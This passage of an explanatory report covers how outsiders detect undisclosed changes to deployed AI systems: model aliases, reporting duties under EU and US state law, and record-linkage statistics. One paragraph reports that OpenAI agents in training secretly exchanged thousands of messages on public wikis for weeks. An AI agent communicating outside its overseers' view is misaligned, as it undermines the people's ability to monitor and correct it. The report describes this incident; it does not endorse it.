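# Detecting undisclosed changes in AI system deployment through external records

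## What is an undisclosed change, and what counts as an external record?

Most people use artificial intelligence (AI) as a service, with the model running on a company's servers. The company can change the system at any time without sending anything to its users, who see only the service's name and its replies. Researchers, customers and regulators who want to know whether a system has changed can read the company's reports and compare them with records that other people keep, as nuclear inspectors and trade statisticians do.

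The Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind a single name. Programmers who build on its models send requests to its API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) and specify a model by name, such as "deepseek-chat". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases behind that name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* dates the first to 17 May 2024 and the tenth to 1 December 2025. Some of the changes were large. With the March 2025 release, the score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would withdraw the name in July.

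A program written in May 2024 could have called "deepseek-chat" throughout this period, with no change to its code, and received answers from ten successive versions. "deepseek-chat" was an alias, a stable name that a company can point at different models over time. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. A name that includes a version number does not always refer to a snapshot. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model in September 2026, it temporarily routed requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to the newer V4.1 Flash.

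DeepSeek published every release with a date, and often with test results. A programmer who followed the log knew about each switch, but someone using another company's app built on "deepseek-chat" had probably never heard of the log. Disclosure is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what a company publishes, how precisely, and who is likely to read it.

### The parts of a deployed system

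A deployed AI system is everything a user interacts with: the model and its instructions, filters, tools, routing and hosting. The developer builds the model, the operator puts it to use, and the host runs it on its servers. One company may do all three. Abraham and Bucknall divide the system into three layers, and each can change.

The model layer is the model itself, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that training produces. A developer can change the weights by training the model further, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers and hosts can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. Together AI, a hosting company, publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the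 same weights.

The system layer surrounds the model and includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), classifiers that block certain questions or answers, documents and tools the model can use, rules that route a question to one model or another, and the computation budget for each answer. Small edits to this layer can have visible effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, asking for less wordy answers. The model's weights stayed the same, but by Anthropic's account the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. The company withdrew the instruction four days later.

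The surface layer is where the user interacts with the system, for example a chatbot, a phone app or the API. The same model can behave differently on different surfaces. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for instance, runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. An update may also reach only some surfaces. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek upgraded the V4-Flash model behind its API but left its app and website unchanged.

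Behaviour can shift even when nobody has changed any of these layers. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts for *AI Impermanence* and concluded that AI systems change by accident, through updates, or by design, as when a system keeps learning from new data. They cite the grocery delivery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed shopping habits. An outsider who measured only the drop in accuracy might have concluded that Instacart had replaced the model.

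### Changes in capabilities, compute use and user base

The layers describe where in the system a change occurs. Most outside purposes depend more on what the change is and whether it affects capabilities, compute use or the user base.

A change in capabilities alters what the system can do. When "deepseek-v4-flash" was rerouted, for example, the name passed from a text-only model to one that can also interpret images. A new filter or a withdrawn tool may instead remove an ability that the weights still support.

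Compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model (training compute) or to run it (inference compute). On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of Claude Code from high to medium because the interface appeared to freeze while the model worked through long problems, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Users had the same model, but it did less calculation for each answer. Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about quality to this and two other changes. If a developer instead fills a new data centre with chips to train a larger model, training compute rises, but users of the existing service may notice nothing.

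The user base consists of the people, organisations and automated agents with access to a system. In November 2026 DeepSeek gave outside developers access to several functions previously limited to its own app, such as web search and reading uploaded files, and announced the change publicly. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own organisation without public release, is much harder to observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, notes that a model's wider effects on society may appear late if its developer uses it only internally, for instance to speed up AI research.

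### Disclosure, silent updates and update opacity

A company discloses a change when it tells someone outside the company about it. It may tell the public through a change log or a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests). It may also tell a regulator, often in confidence and sometimes because the law requires it, or write to its customers. A notice to one of these audiences may not reach the others, so it is always worth asking who was not told.

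Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects the behaviour users see and is not publicly disclosed. This definition covers changes that a company reports only to a regulator, as well as unannounced adjustments to a safety filter, even if the weights stay the same. For their survey of company practices, they applied a stricter test, under which a disclosure must link the change to a named version and an effective date. DeepSeek's log entries for "deepseek-chat" pass this test, but a general notice that an assistant "has improved" would fail even if it were true. They also caution that missing disclosure is not evidence of misconduct or intent to deceive.

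This definition depends largely on the word "materially." In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) treat a change as material when it is significant enough in a particular context of use to affect whether people are justified in relying on the system. The same retraining may therefore be trivial for one group of users and serious for another. Ferrario and Hatherley reject disclosing every change, which would overwhelm users with notices of little value, and disclosing none, which would leave people trusting a system that no longer behaves as they had learned to expect. Freezing updates would not help either, since systems deteriorate as the world around them changes.

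Ferrario and Hatherley's paper builds on update opacity, a concept Hatherley introduced in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). Suppose the earlier version of a model produced output z for input x, and the current version produces a different output y for the same x. Update opacity occurs when even an expert who inspects the model cannot explain why the output changed. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, this can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because the user cannot access it, or because the user cannot absorb it in the form available. A clinician in the middle of acute care, for example, has no time to read technical release notes.

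Update opacity and silent updates are separate problems, although they often occur together. Even a fully documented release can leave users unable to explain a new answer. DeepSeek's benchmark scores, for example, would not have helped explain why one particular question now received a different reply. External records mostly help with silent updates, because they can help establish that something changed and roughly when, but only rarely why a given output is different.

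### External records and the people who keep them

A record is external if it bears on an AI system and the party under scrutiny does not control it. DeepSeek's change log does not qualify, because DeepSeek could rewrite it at any time, but a copy in a web archive does. The archived copy still contains only what DeepSeek chose to write, so independent custody of a record does not amount to independent observation of the system. Similarly, a customer can safely store the model name that an API returns with each answer, but the name is still the company's own assertion.

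Other companies keep many of the relevant records. Chip sellers know who bought their products, electricity suppliers know how much power a site draws, and cloud hosts publish lists of the models they offer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which authorities would compare the computing clusters that developers declare with records of chip sales. This would reveal chips that were sold but never declared. Most such records are commercial secrets, so outsiders without legal powers see only a fraction of them.

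Governments hold building and power permits, procurement files and regulators' databases, many of which are open to the public. Satellite images, from states or commercial vendors, can supplement these records. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and according to the treaty proposal, the power lines serving industrial sites with comparable needs are visible even in public satellite imagery. These sources provide evidence of physical capacity but give little indication of which model runs inside the building, or for whom.

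Web archives preserve what companies used to publish. When current documentation had changed or was insufficient, Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed the earlier state from Internet Archive copies made twelve, six, three and one months before their assessment.

Users also keep records, usually without intending to, in the form of stored conversations, saved test results and public complaints. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic began investigating users' reports in early March 2026, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and at first could not reproduce the problems in its internal use or tests. Users were right that something had changed, but their complaints did little to identify what, because three changes had affected different groups of users on different schedules.

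The owners of websites that AI agents visit are a newer group of record keepers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing and editing pages, and it can leave traces on servers its developer does not run. In September 2026, four outside researchers reported that agents OpenAI was training had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, according to a summary in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks and had not disclosed it.

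An audit trail differs from all of these because the company under scrutiny often keeps it. Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describes it as a chronological, tamper-evident ledger from which others can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. "Tamper-evident" means that later alterations leave a detectable trace. Without that property, or a copy held by someone else, an internal log is no stronger evidence than any other statement by the company.

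### Comparing a report with a record

To detect an undisclosed change, an investigator establishes the reported state, finds an independent record of the actual state, and compares the two. Suppose a developer states that a model snapshot has not changed since March. A customer asked it the same hundred questions in March and in June and stored the replies. If the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would produce, there is a discrepancy, meaning a difference between matched records that nobody has yet explained.

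Nuclear inspectors use the term in much the same way. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a facility's records, or between those records and a state's reports or the inspectors' observations. A discrepancy may lead to a finding that material is missing only if it has no innocent or otherwise satisfactory explanation. The IAEA has a large advantage over people who study AI systems from outside, because most of its information comes from states' declarations and its own activities, including inspections. Open sources and third parties supply the rest. Outsiders in AI can send test questions to a service, but they seldom have a right to inspect the facilities, so they rely heavily on the kind of evidence that the IAEA uses as a supplement.

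In trade statistics, two countries record every shipment independently. Britain's figure for imports from France should equal France's figure for exports to Britain, but the two often disagree. The UK government's guide *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023) lists innocent causes, which correspond closely to four possible explanations of a discrepancy in records about an AI system.

An undisclosed change is a change to an AI system's deployment that the company did not report. Its counterpart in trade is fraud or undeclared goods, although the company may not have reported the change because it thought it too small to mention.

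Another is clerical error. A French firm that orders goods from a British company may declare them as British because the invoice came from Britain, even though the lorry came from Germany. AI documentation also contains mistakes. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used the model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

A time lag can produce the same appearance. During 2021, British importers could file customs declarations for many goods from the EU up to 175 days after the goods arrived, so a shipment could appear in the exporting country's records months before it appeared in Britain's. Similarly, a developer may replace a model on Monday and update the documentation on Friday, and a building permit may be issued many months before the first chip is running.

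The last explanation is that the two records use different definitions and both are correct. When an Irish company's aircraft refuels at a British airport, Britain counts an export of fuel to Ireland, but Ireland counts no import. Similarly, Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock kept listing it until 10 September, 143 days later. "Retired" referred to Anthropic's own API, and anyone who took it to mean that the model was unavailable everywhere would have wrongly seen a contradiction.

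All four explanations assume that the two records concern the same system. If the records concern different systems, the investigator has made a false match. Otherwise, repeated observation helps to distinguish the explanations by revealing patterns that a single observation cannot. A mismatch caused by a time lag disappears once the slower record is updated, while one caused by a difference of definition tends to recur in every comparable entry. Clerical errors are usually isolated. An unreported change typically begins on a particular date and persists until the company reverses it.

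## Which changes must developers and operators report?

An outside record can contradict a report only if the report makes specific claims. Reports required by law are among the most precise, because the law specifies who must report what, to whom and by when. As of December 2026, the main reporting duties come from the European Union and California, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. These duties mostly concern new models and severe risks, and only some provisions cover routine changes to a running service.

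### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (roughly, the developer or the company that markets the system under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change, made after the system reached the market, that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

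Providers must also enter high-risk systems in an EU database and keep the entries up to date. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. A provider who concludes that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk must still register it, but with less detail.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. The requirements for systems in listed fields such as employment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The registration article kept its original date of August 2026, but it depends on a classification that the regulation postponed, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027. The regulation also shortened the entries for systems that providers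 consider low-risk, so providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for that judgement or list the member states where the system is available. Outsiders could have checked both.

The high-risk rules also exempt systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a recruiting tool was first sold in 2026 and significantly redesigned in 2028, leaving the redesign unreported could hide that the high-risk rules had begun to apply to it.

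### General-purpose models in the European Union

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's cumulative training compute reaches 10^25 operations, or when they expect it to, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The notification includes the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it. This duty can arise before release, so it is one of the few that could reveal a model the public has never used.

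Later changes to the same model seldom lead to a new notification. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, any later change by the original provider is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 further operations. A host that only stores the weights at lower precision uses a negligible fraction of that. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to balance innovation and regulation, and adds that a company above it need only document its own modification.

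The most detailed duty to report updates is in a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the code, developers of the most advanced models write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and update it when its risk assessment no longer holds. The grounds for an update include material changes in what the model can do, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute, and material changes in how people use it. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before the change reaches the market. Developers also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

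Each updated report contains a changelog with a version number and date, both of which are needed for record matching. Developers send the report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, but the public gets at most a summary. Developers publish one only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. They may also decline to sign the code and show compliance in other ways (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026.

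### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The statute's central section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

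These large developers must also publish a safety framework, including how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report. Each developer therefore writes its own test for which updates it must report. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Publishing the test is still useful because outsiders can hold the company to it.

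The transparency section of New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words, including the self-written test (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The act also requires large developers to file a disclosure with the state's Department of Financial Services and to renew it every two years, on a transfer of ownership, or when the filed information materially changes. The filing covers names, addresses, owners and contacts (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), so a company could replace every model it runs without having to amend it.

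### User counts and public inventories

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines, apart from small ones, to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million users, the Commission can designate it as "very large", and it must then assess its risks and undergo yearly audits. An AI system may be such a service or form part of one, and the European Union's 2026 amendment puts the Commission in charge of supervising those systems under the AI Act. But the average does not show whether the company has opened its service to schools or ministries, and it leaves out businesses that reach a model only through an API.

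Public-sector inventories describe uses in more detail. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year and publish the list, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. California's AB 302 (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use, and to report to the legislature each year. Because these duties are annual, a tool that an agency adopts just after one inventory may remain unlisted for almost a year. A supplier can also replace the model inside a listed tool without making the entry false.

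| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Public? | Outside record that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: new conformity assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Substantial modification of a high-risk system | Provider's own file or an assessment body; authorities on request | No | Customers' stored test results; contracts showing a new use |
| EU: registration of high-risk systems | Market entry, then changes to the entry | EU database | Mostly | Procurement notices; archived sales pages |
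| EU: notification of large models | 10^25 training operations, reached or expected | Commission | No, but the Commission publishes a list of models | Chip sales; power records |
| EU code: Model Report update | Material change in capabilities, use or risk; otherwise every six months for top models | AI Office | Summary at most | Stored service responses; archived documentation |
| California: transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Cloud hosts' model lists; service responses |
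| California: summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No | Power records; traces that agents leave on other people's servers |
| New York: transparency report (from January 2027) | As in California | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions | As in California |
| New York: disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Every two years, or a change in ownership or filed details | Department of Financial Services | List of filers only | Company registers; securities filings |
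| EU: user numbers | At least every six months | Service's website; authorities on request | Yes | App download and web traffic estimates |
| US federal AI inventory | Yearly | Office of Management and Budget | Yes, with exemptions | Contracts and spending records |
| California AI inventory | Yearly | State legislature | Yes, as a report to the legislature | State procurement files |

### Changes that the duties miss

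Both American state laws tie their transparency reports to a frontier model, which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) describes as a broadly trained model above a compute threshold. A safety filter that runs beside the model does not fit easily into that definition, so a company that loosens the filter without changing the weights can reasonably maintain that it has not modified the model. The EU code covers more, because a weaker filter may undermine the risk assessment in the Model Report. A stricter filter that blocks harmless medical questions probably would not undermine that assessment, though it would matter a great deal to some users.

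Changes in routing are even harder to capture through reporting requirements. A company that starts sending half its users' questions to a smaller, cheaper model has changed what those users receive, but it may have reported both models correctly months before. The transparency reports that California requires would not show how the service divides questions between them.

The EU code gives an increase in inference compute as an example of a reportable change, since more compute can make a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. Anthropic made the opposite change in March 2026, when it lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code. The American threshold counts only training compute, including later fine-tuning. Laws written to prevent catastrophes are therefore of little help to customers whose service has become worse.

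The public reports largely omit internal deployment. New York defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) likewise describes California's report as due when a third party gets access. A developer can therefore use a new model for months to write its own software before it has to publish anything. The main exception is California's regular summaries of risks from internal use, but these go to a state office in confidence and cover only the assessments the developer has made. In the EU, the notification at 10^25 operations may reveal that an internally used model exists, but not what its developer does with it.

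### Why "substantial" is hard to apply

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the EU definition of substantial modification to invented cases. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. All three supported or commented on the series that includes this paper. In the paper's clearest case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. The purpose, data and functions have all changed, and CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

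It is harder to tell whether smaller changes must be reported. The retailer might apply the system to all its vacancies, or retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page, changing who gets an interview without changing any code. Or the supplier might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. In each case, the duty to report depends heavily on whether the change was foreseen in the initial assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to draw up that assessment, and outsiders cannot normally read it. A customer may therefore be able to prove that the supplier has replaced the model but not whether the supplier had to report it.

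In CERRE's example, a hospital uses four systems from different suppliers. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The supplier of the risk model recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, even though nobody has changed the alarm system, because the meaning of a "high-risk" score has shifted. The systems together now behave differently, although neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification.

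General-purpose systems have no initial assessment to compare changes with. If a company gives all its staff a chatbot and some of them use it to compare job candidates, it is unclear whether the company has turned it into a high-risk recruiting system. This is harder to determine for agents, which may take on such tasks without anyone assigning them. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

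The meaning of "material" is similarly unclear, partly because the laws apply it to different things. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any "material modification" of its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define the term. The word applies to a policy document in SB 53, to company details in New York's disclosure statement, and to a model's capabilities and use in the EU code. An investigator who finds no notice of a "material change" needs to check which kind of change the notice would have covered.

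### Three triggers in place of one word

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this vocabulary with three triggers, each with its own consequence, based on what developers and others can measure or log.

A capability trigger applies when a system's score on a set of benchmarks moves beyond a defined threshold, when the system refuses markedly more or fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the system. DeepSeek's March 2025 update would be an obvious candidate for this trigger because of its large gain in mathematics.

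Under a drift trigger, a developer would have to update its documentation when a system's answers to a large, fixed set of questions change by more than a calibrated threshold, even if the system has become neither better nor more dangerous. For example, a model might keep the same name but return correctly formatted data to a program less often than before.

Under a component trigger, the company must log any change to a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, routing, tool access or the inference budget. It must do so within a fixed period, whether or not the change affects behaviour. The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code and the later instruction about wordiness would both have qualified on the day Anthropic introduced them.

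The proposal would close much of the reporting gap for filters and routing. It also suits record matching, because outsiders who can send questions to a service can test for drift and then look for the corresponding log entry. However, the list of components does not include changes in numerical precision, so a host that compresses a model would have to report the compression only if the answers changed enough.

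Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their thresholds are illustrative, and they do not try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much. Companies could tune their systems to the official test questions while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the questions, or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The scheme suits services that a company hosts itself much better than open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Another weakness is that only one person scored the companies in the survey behind the proposal, although a co-author later audited the evidence.

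They also doubt that disclosure is enough while contracts obstruct testing. Six of the nine developers they studied prohibit benchmarking in their terms or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. They therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors, possibly on condition that testers publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

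### How much should companies disclose?

Reporting every change could expose trade secrets. A system prompt or routing rule may take months to develop, and a dated list of edits could show competitors what a company is trying to improve. Developers can limit this exposure by logging, for example, that the routing changed on 3 May without including the new rule. SB 53 already lets developers make redactions to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those secrets permit and keep the full text for five years. Abraham and Bucknall conclude from Together AI's disclosure of numerical precision that other hosts omit this information by choice, not out of technical necessity.

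The security objection is stronger. A notice that a company has relaxed its filter for chemistry questions would be useful to someone seeking help with a weapon, even if it gave no technical detail. Confidential reporting to a regulator largely meets this concern, and both the EU code and SB 53 allow companies to withhold such information from the public. But customers and researchers then cannot compare their own records with what the company reported.

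The EU's 2026 amendment justified the later dates and shorter registration entries partly on the grounds that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary chatbot users into providers of high-risk systems. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the expense, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks. Such rules can therefore coexist with innovation, but the comparison does not establish how much they would cost a company that edits its prompts every week.

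Ferrario and Hatherley rejected full disclosure because it would flood users with trivial notices. How serious this problem would be depends on the kind of change. DeepSeek's ten releases behind "deepseek-chat" came about two months apart, and a customer could easily have read ten notices. Edits to prompts and filters are probably far more frequent. If companies recorded them in a searchable log, users would not have to read about each one, and an investigator with suspicious answers from 16 April could look up that date. Companies could keep direct notices for changes that cross a capability or drift threshold. This answers the objection about volume fairly well, but companies and regulators would still have to agree on the thresholds, and nobody has yet shown where they should lie.

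## How are records matched, and how sure can a match be?

Before comparing a company's log entry with a permit or a contract, an investigator has to establish that both concern the same system. Record keepers rarely share a numbering scheme, and they often use different names for the same thing. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly to link records about people. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics set out a general method in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, and analysts still use it widely. The method can wrongly match records of different things, and it can also fail to match records of the same thing.

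### One thing under several names

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, numbered HQ0883-25-9-0012. HigherGov, a commercial database of public contracts, lists the same agreement as HQ08832590012 and gives its value as "up to $1,999,999", a hundredth of the official figure. The values probably differ because the department was committing $1,999,998 at the time of the award, according to the official notice. OpenAI announced the contract under its OpenAI for Government initiative, which also covers the product ChatGPT Gov. The notice describes the work as prototype "frontier AI capabilities" and names no product, so a search of contract notices for "ChatGPT" would have missed it.

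Model aliases also make records harder to match. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. On Google's developer forum, Ravi_Sharma87 asked in *Inconsistent Model Name* why requests sent to "gemini-flash-latest" appeared on the usage dashboard as "gemini-2.5-flash", and was told that the alias stood for that model at the time. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, another customer complained that Google's cloud platform returned only the alias, and asked whether the alias switched there on the same dates as in Google's other API. An investigator therefore needs the date and platform as well as the name to match two such records.

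In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines power data centres for xAI, the developer of Grok. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which sets conditions for the turbines, names only MZX Tech LLC, of 2875 Stanton Road. A letter from the state's environment department, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025), links that company to xAI. It is addressed to an xAI vice president and concerns turbines at the same address, for use during construction of a "separate standalone" MZX Tech project. That wording doesn't establish who owns MZX Tech, but a court complaint by the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI. In its *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue*, Earthjustice accuses MZX Tech LLC and X.AI Corp., but also lists the registered agent for Space Exploration Technologies Corp.,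 better known as SpaceX, among the recipients.

### From two lists to matched entries

Matching starts with putting the fields in a common form. The two contract numbers are identical once the hyphens are removed. The Mississippi address appears in the three documents as "Stanton Road South", "Stanton Road S." and "Stanton Road", so the investigator needs a rule for abbreviations and missing suffixes. Aliases need a dated lookup table. Keeping the original entry beside the cleaned one is sensible, because a rule that ignores "South" could also treat two different streets as one.

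Comparing every record in one file with every record in another soon becomes impractical, since two files of 100,000 records each produce ten billion pairs. Investigators therefore use blocking, comparing only records that share some feature, such as a county or a month. *Aggregating Pre‐Hospital and In‐Hospital Databases of Trauma Patients*, for example, compared each hospital record only with emergency records from a 24-hour window around the patient's arrival.

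Fellegi and Sunter showed that blocking reduces false matches but adds missed ones, because the procedure treats every pair outside the blocks as a non-match without comparing the records. An investigator who blocked on company name would never compare the Southaven order with a record filed under xAI, but one who blocked on county would. A common remedy is to run the comparison several times with different blocks and pool the results.

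Each remaining pair then gets a score, which rises with every field that agrees and falls with every field that disagrees. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one count as non-matches, and a person reviews those in between. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that this rule is optimal in the sense that it sends as few pairs as possible to the reviewer for fixed rates of false matches and false non-matches. Someone still has to choose those rates, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective because analysts usually make it by inspecting pairs or trying several values.

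The original method judges each pair separately, so one record can match several others. The hospital study prevented this by accepting the closest pairs first and using each record only once. That rule makes sense for patients, but it would reject correct matches for an alias that has pointed to ten snapshots, or for a data centre with separate permits for power, water and construction.

Once the matches are settled, the investigator compares what the entries contain, and repeats the comparison later. The end date in HigherGov's entry for the OpenAI agreement changed from June 2026 to June 2027. The Southaven records differ slightly. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI and MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. The list attached to the state's order has 26 turbines with dates up to the end of December, and the next is dated 6 January 2026. The NAACP may have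 rounded to the nearest month, or a turbine may have left the site before the state compiled the list in July 2026.

### What an agreement between two fields is worth

The score comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a pair is a true match, after seeing the evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the records match) ÷ P(evidence if they do not)

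For a field that agrees, the two probabilities are usually written as m, the probability that the field agrees when the records belong together, and u, the probability that it agrees when they do not. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to an open-source matching program, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors lower m, and common values raise u, which is why agreement on an unusual name like "MZX Tech" is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on "Texas".

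If the fields are independent, the investigator can multiply their ratios, or add the base-2 logarithms of the ratios, which are called match weights. A field that agrees has a weight of log2(m/u), and a field that disagrees has a weight of log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. Each additional point of weight doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose an investigator is trying to match a permit with an entry in a list of data centre projects, using these invented values:

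| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Date | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | +3.0 | −2.2 |
| Place | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | +4.2 | −4.2 |

If all three agree, the likelihood ratio is 90 × 8 × 19 = 13,680, or 13.7 points of weight. This is strong evidence, but if the list has about 10,000 wrong entries for each right one, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the final odds are only 1.368 to 1. The probability of a true match is then 1.368 ÷ 2.368, or about 58%.

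Suppose an investigator has 1,000 permits, each with one right entry and 10,000 wrong ones. The right entry agrees on all three fields with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or for 684 permits. A wrong entry agrees on all three only once in 20,000 times, but there are ten million wrong pairs, so about 500 of them agree. Of the roughly 1,184 pairs that agree fully, only 684 are real matches. Requiring full agreement also misses the other 316 true matches.

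Fellegi and Sunter defined their false-match rate as a share of all non-matching pairs, so their proof does not depend on the prior odds. In this example the rate is 0.005%, yet 42% of the accepted matches are wrong. A matching program's very low error rate can therefore mislead readers who don't know what it is a share of.

A pair with a 58% chance of being a real match should go to the human reviewer, though one more good field would often be enough to decide it. If the permit and the list entry also share a project number, with m at 0.9 and u at 0.0001, the probability rises above 99.9%. For the same reason, the shared contract number outweighs the hundredfold difference in value between the two OpenAI entries.

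If the investigator blocks on place, comparing only records from the same place, there are fewer wrong candidates, and the prior odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to 19 in 10,000. These odds already account for the agreement on place. Agreement on name and date multiplies them by 720, which again gives a 58% probability of a match. Counting the agreement on place a second time would wrongly raise the probability to 96%.

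### When fields are not independent

The multiplication assumes that, among matching pairs, an error in the name does not make an error in the address more likely. It also assumes that a chance agreement on the name does not make one on the address more likely among non-matching pairs.

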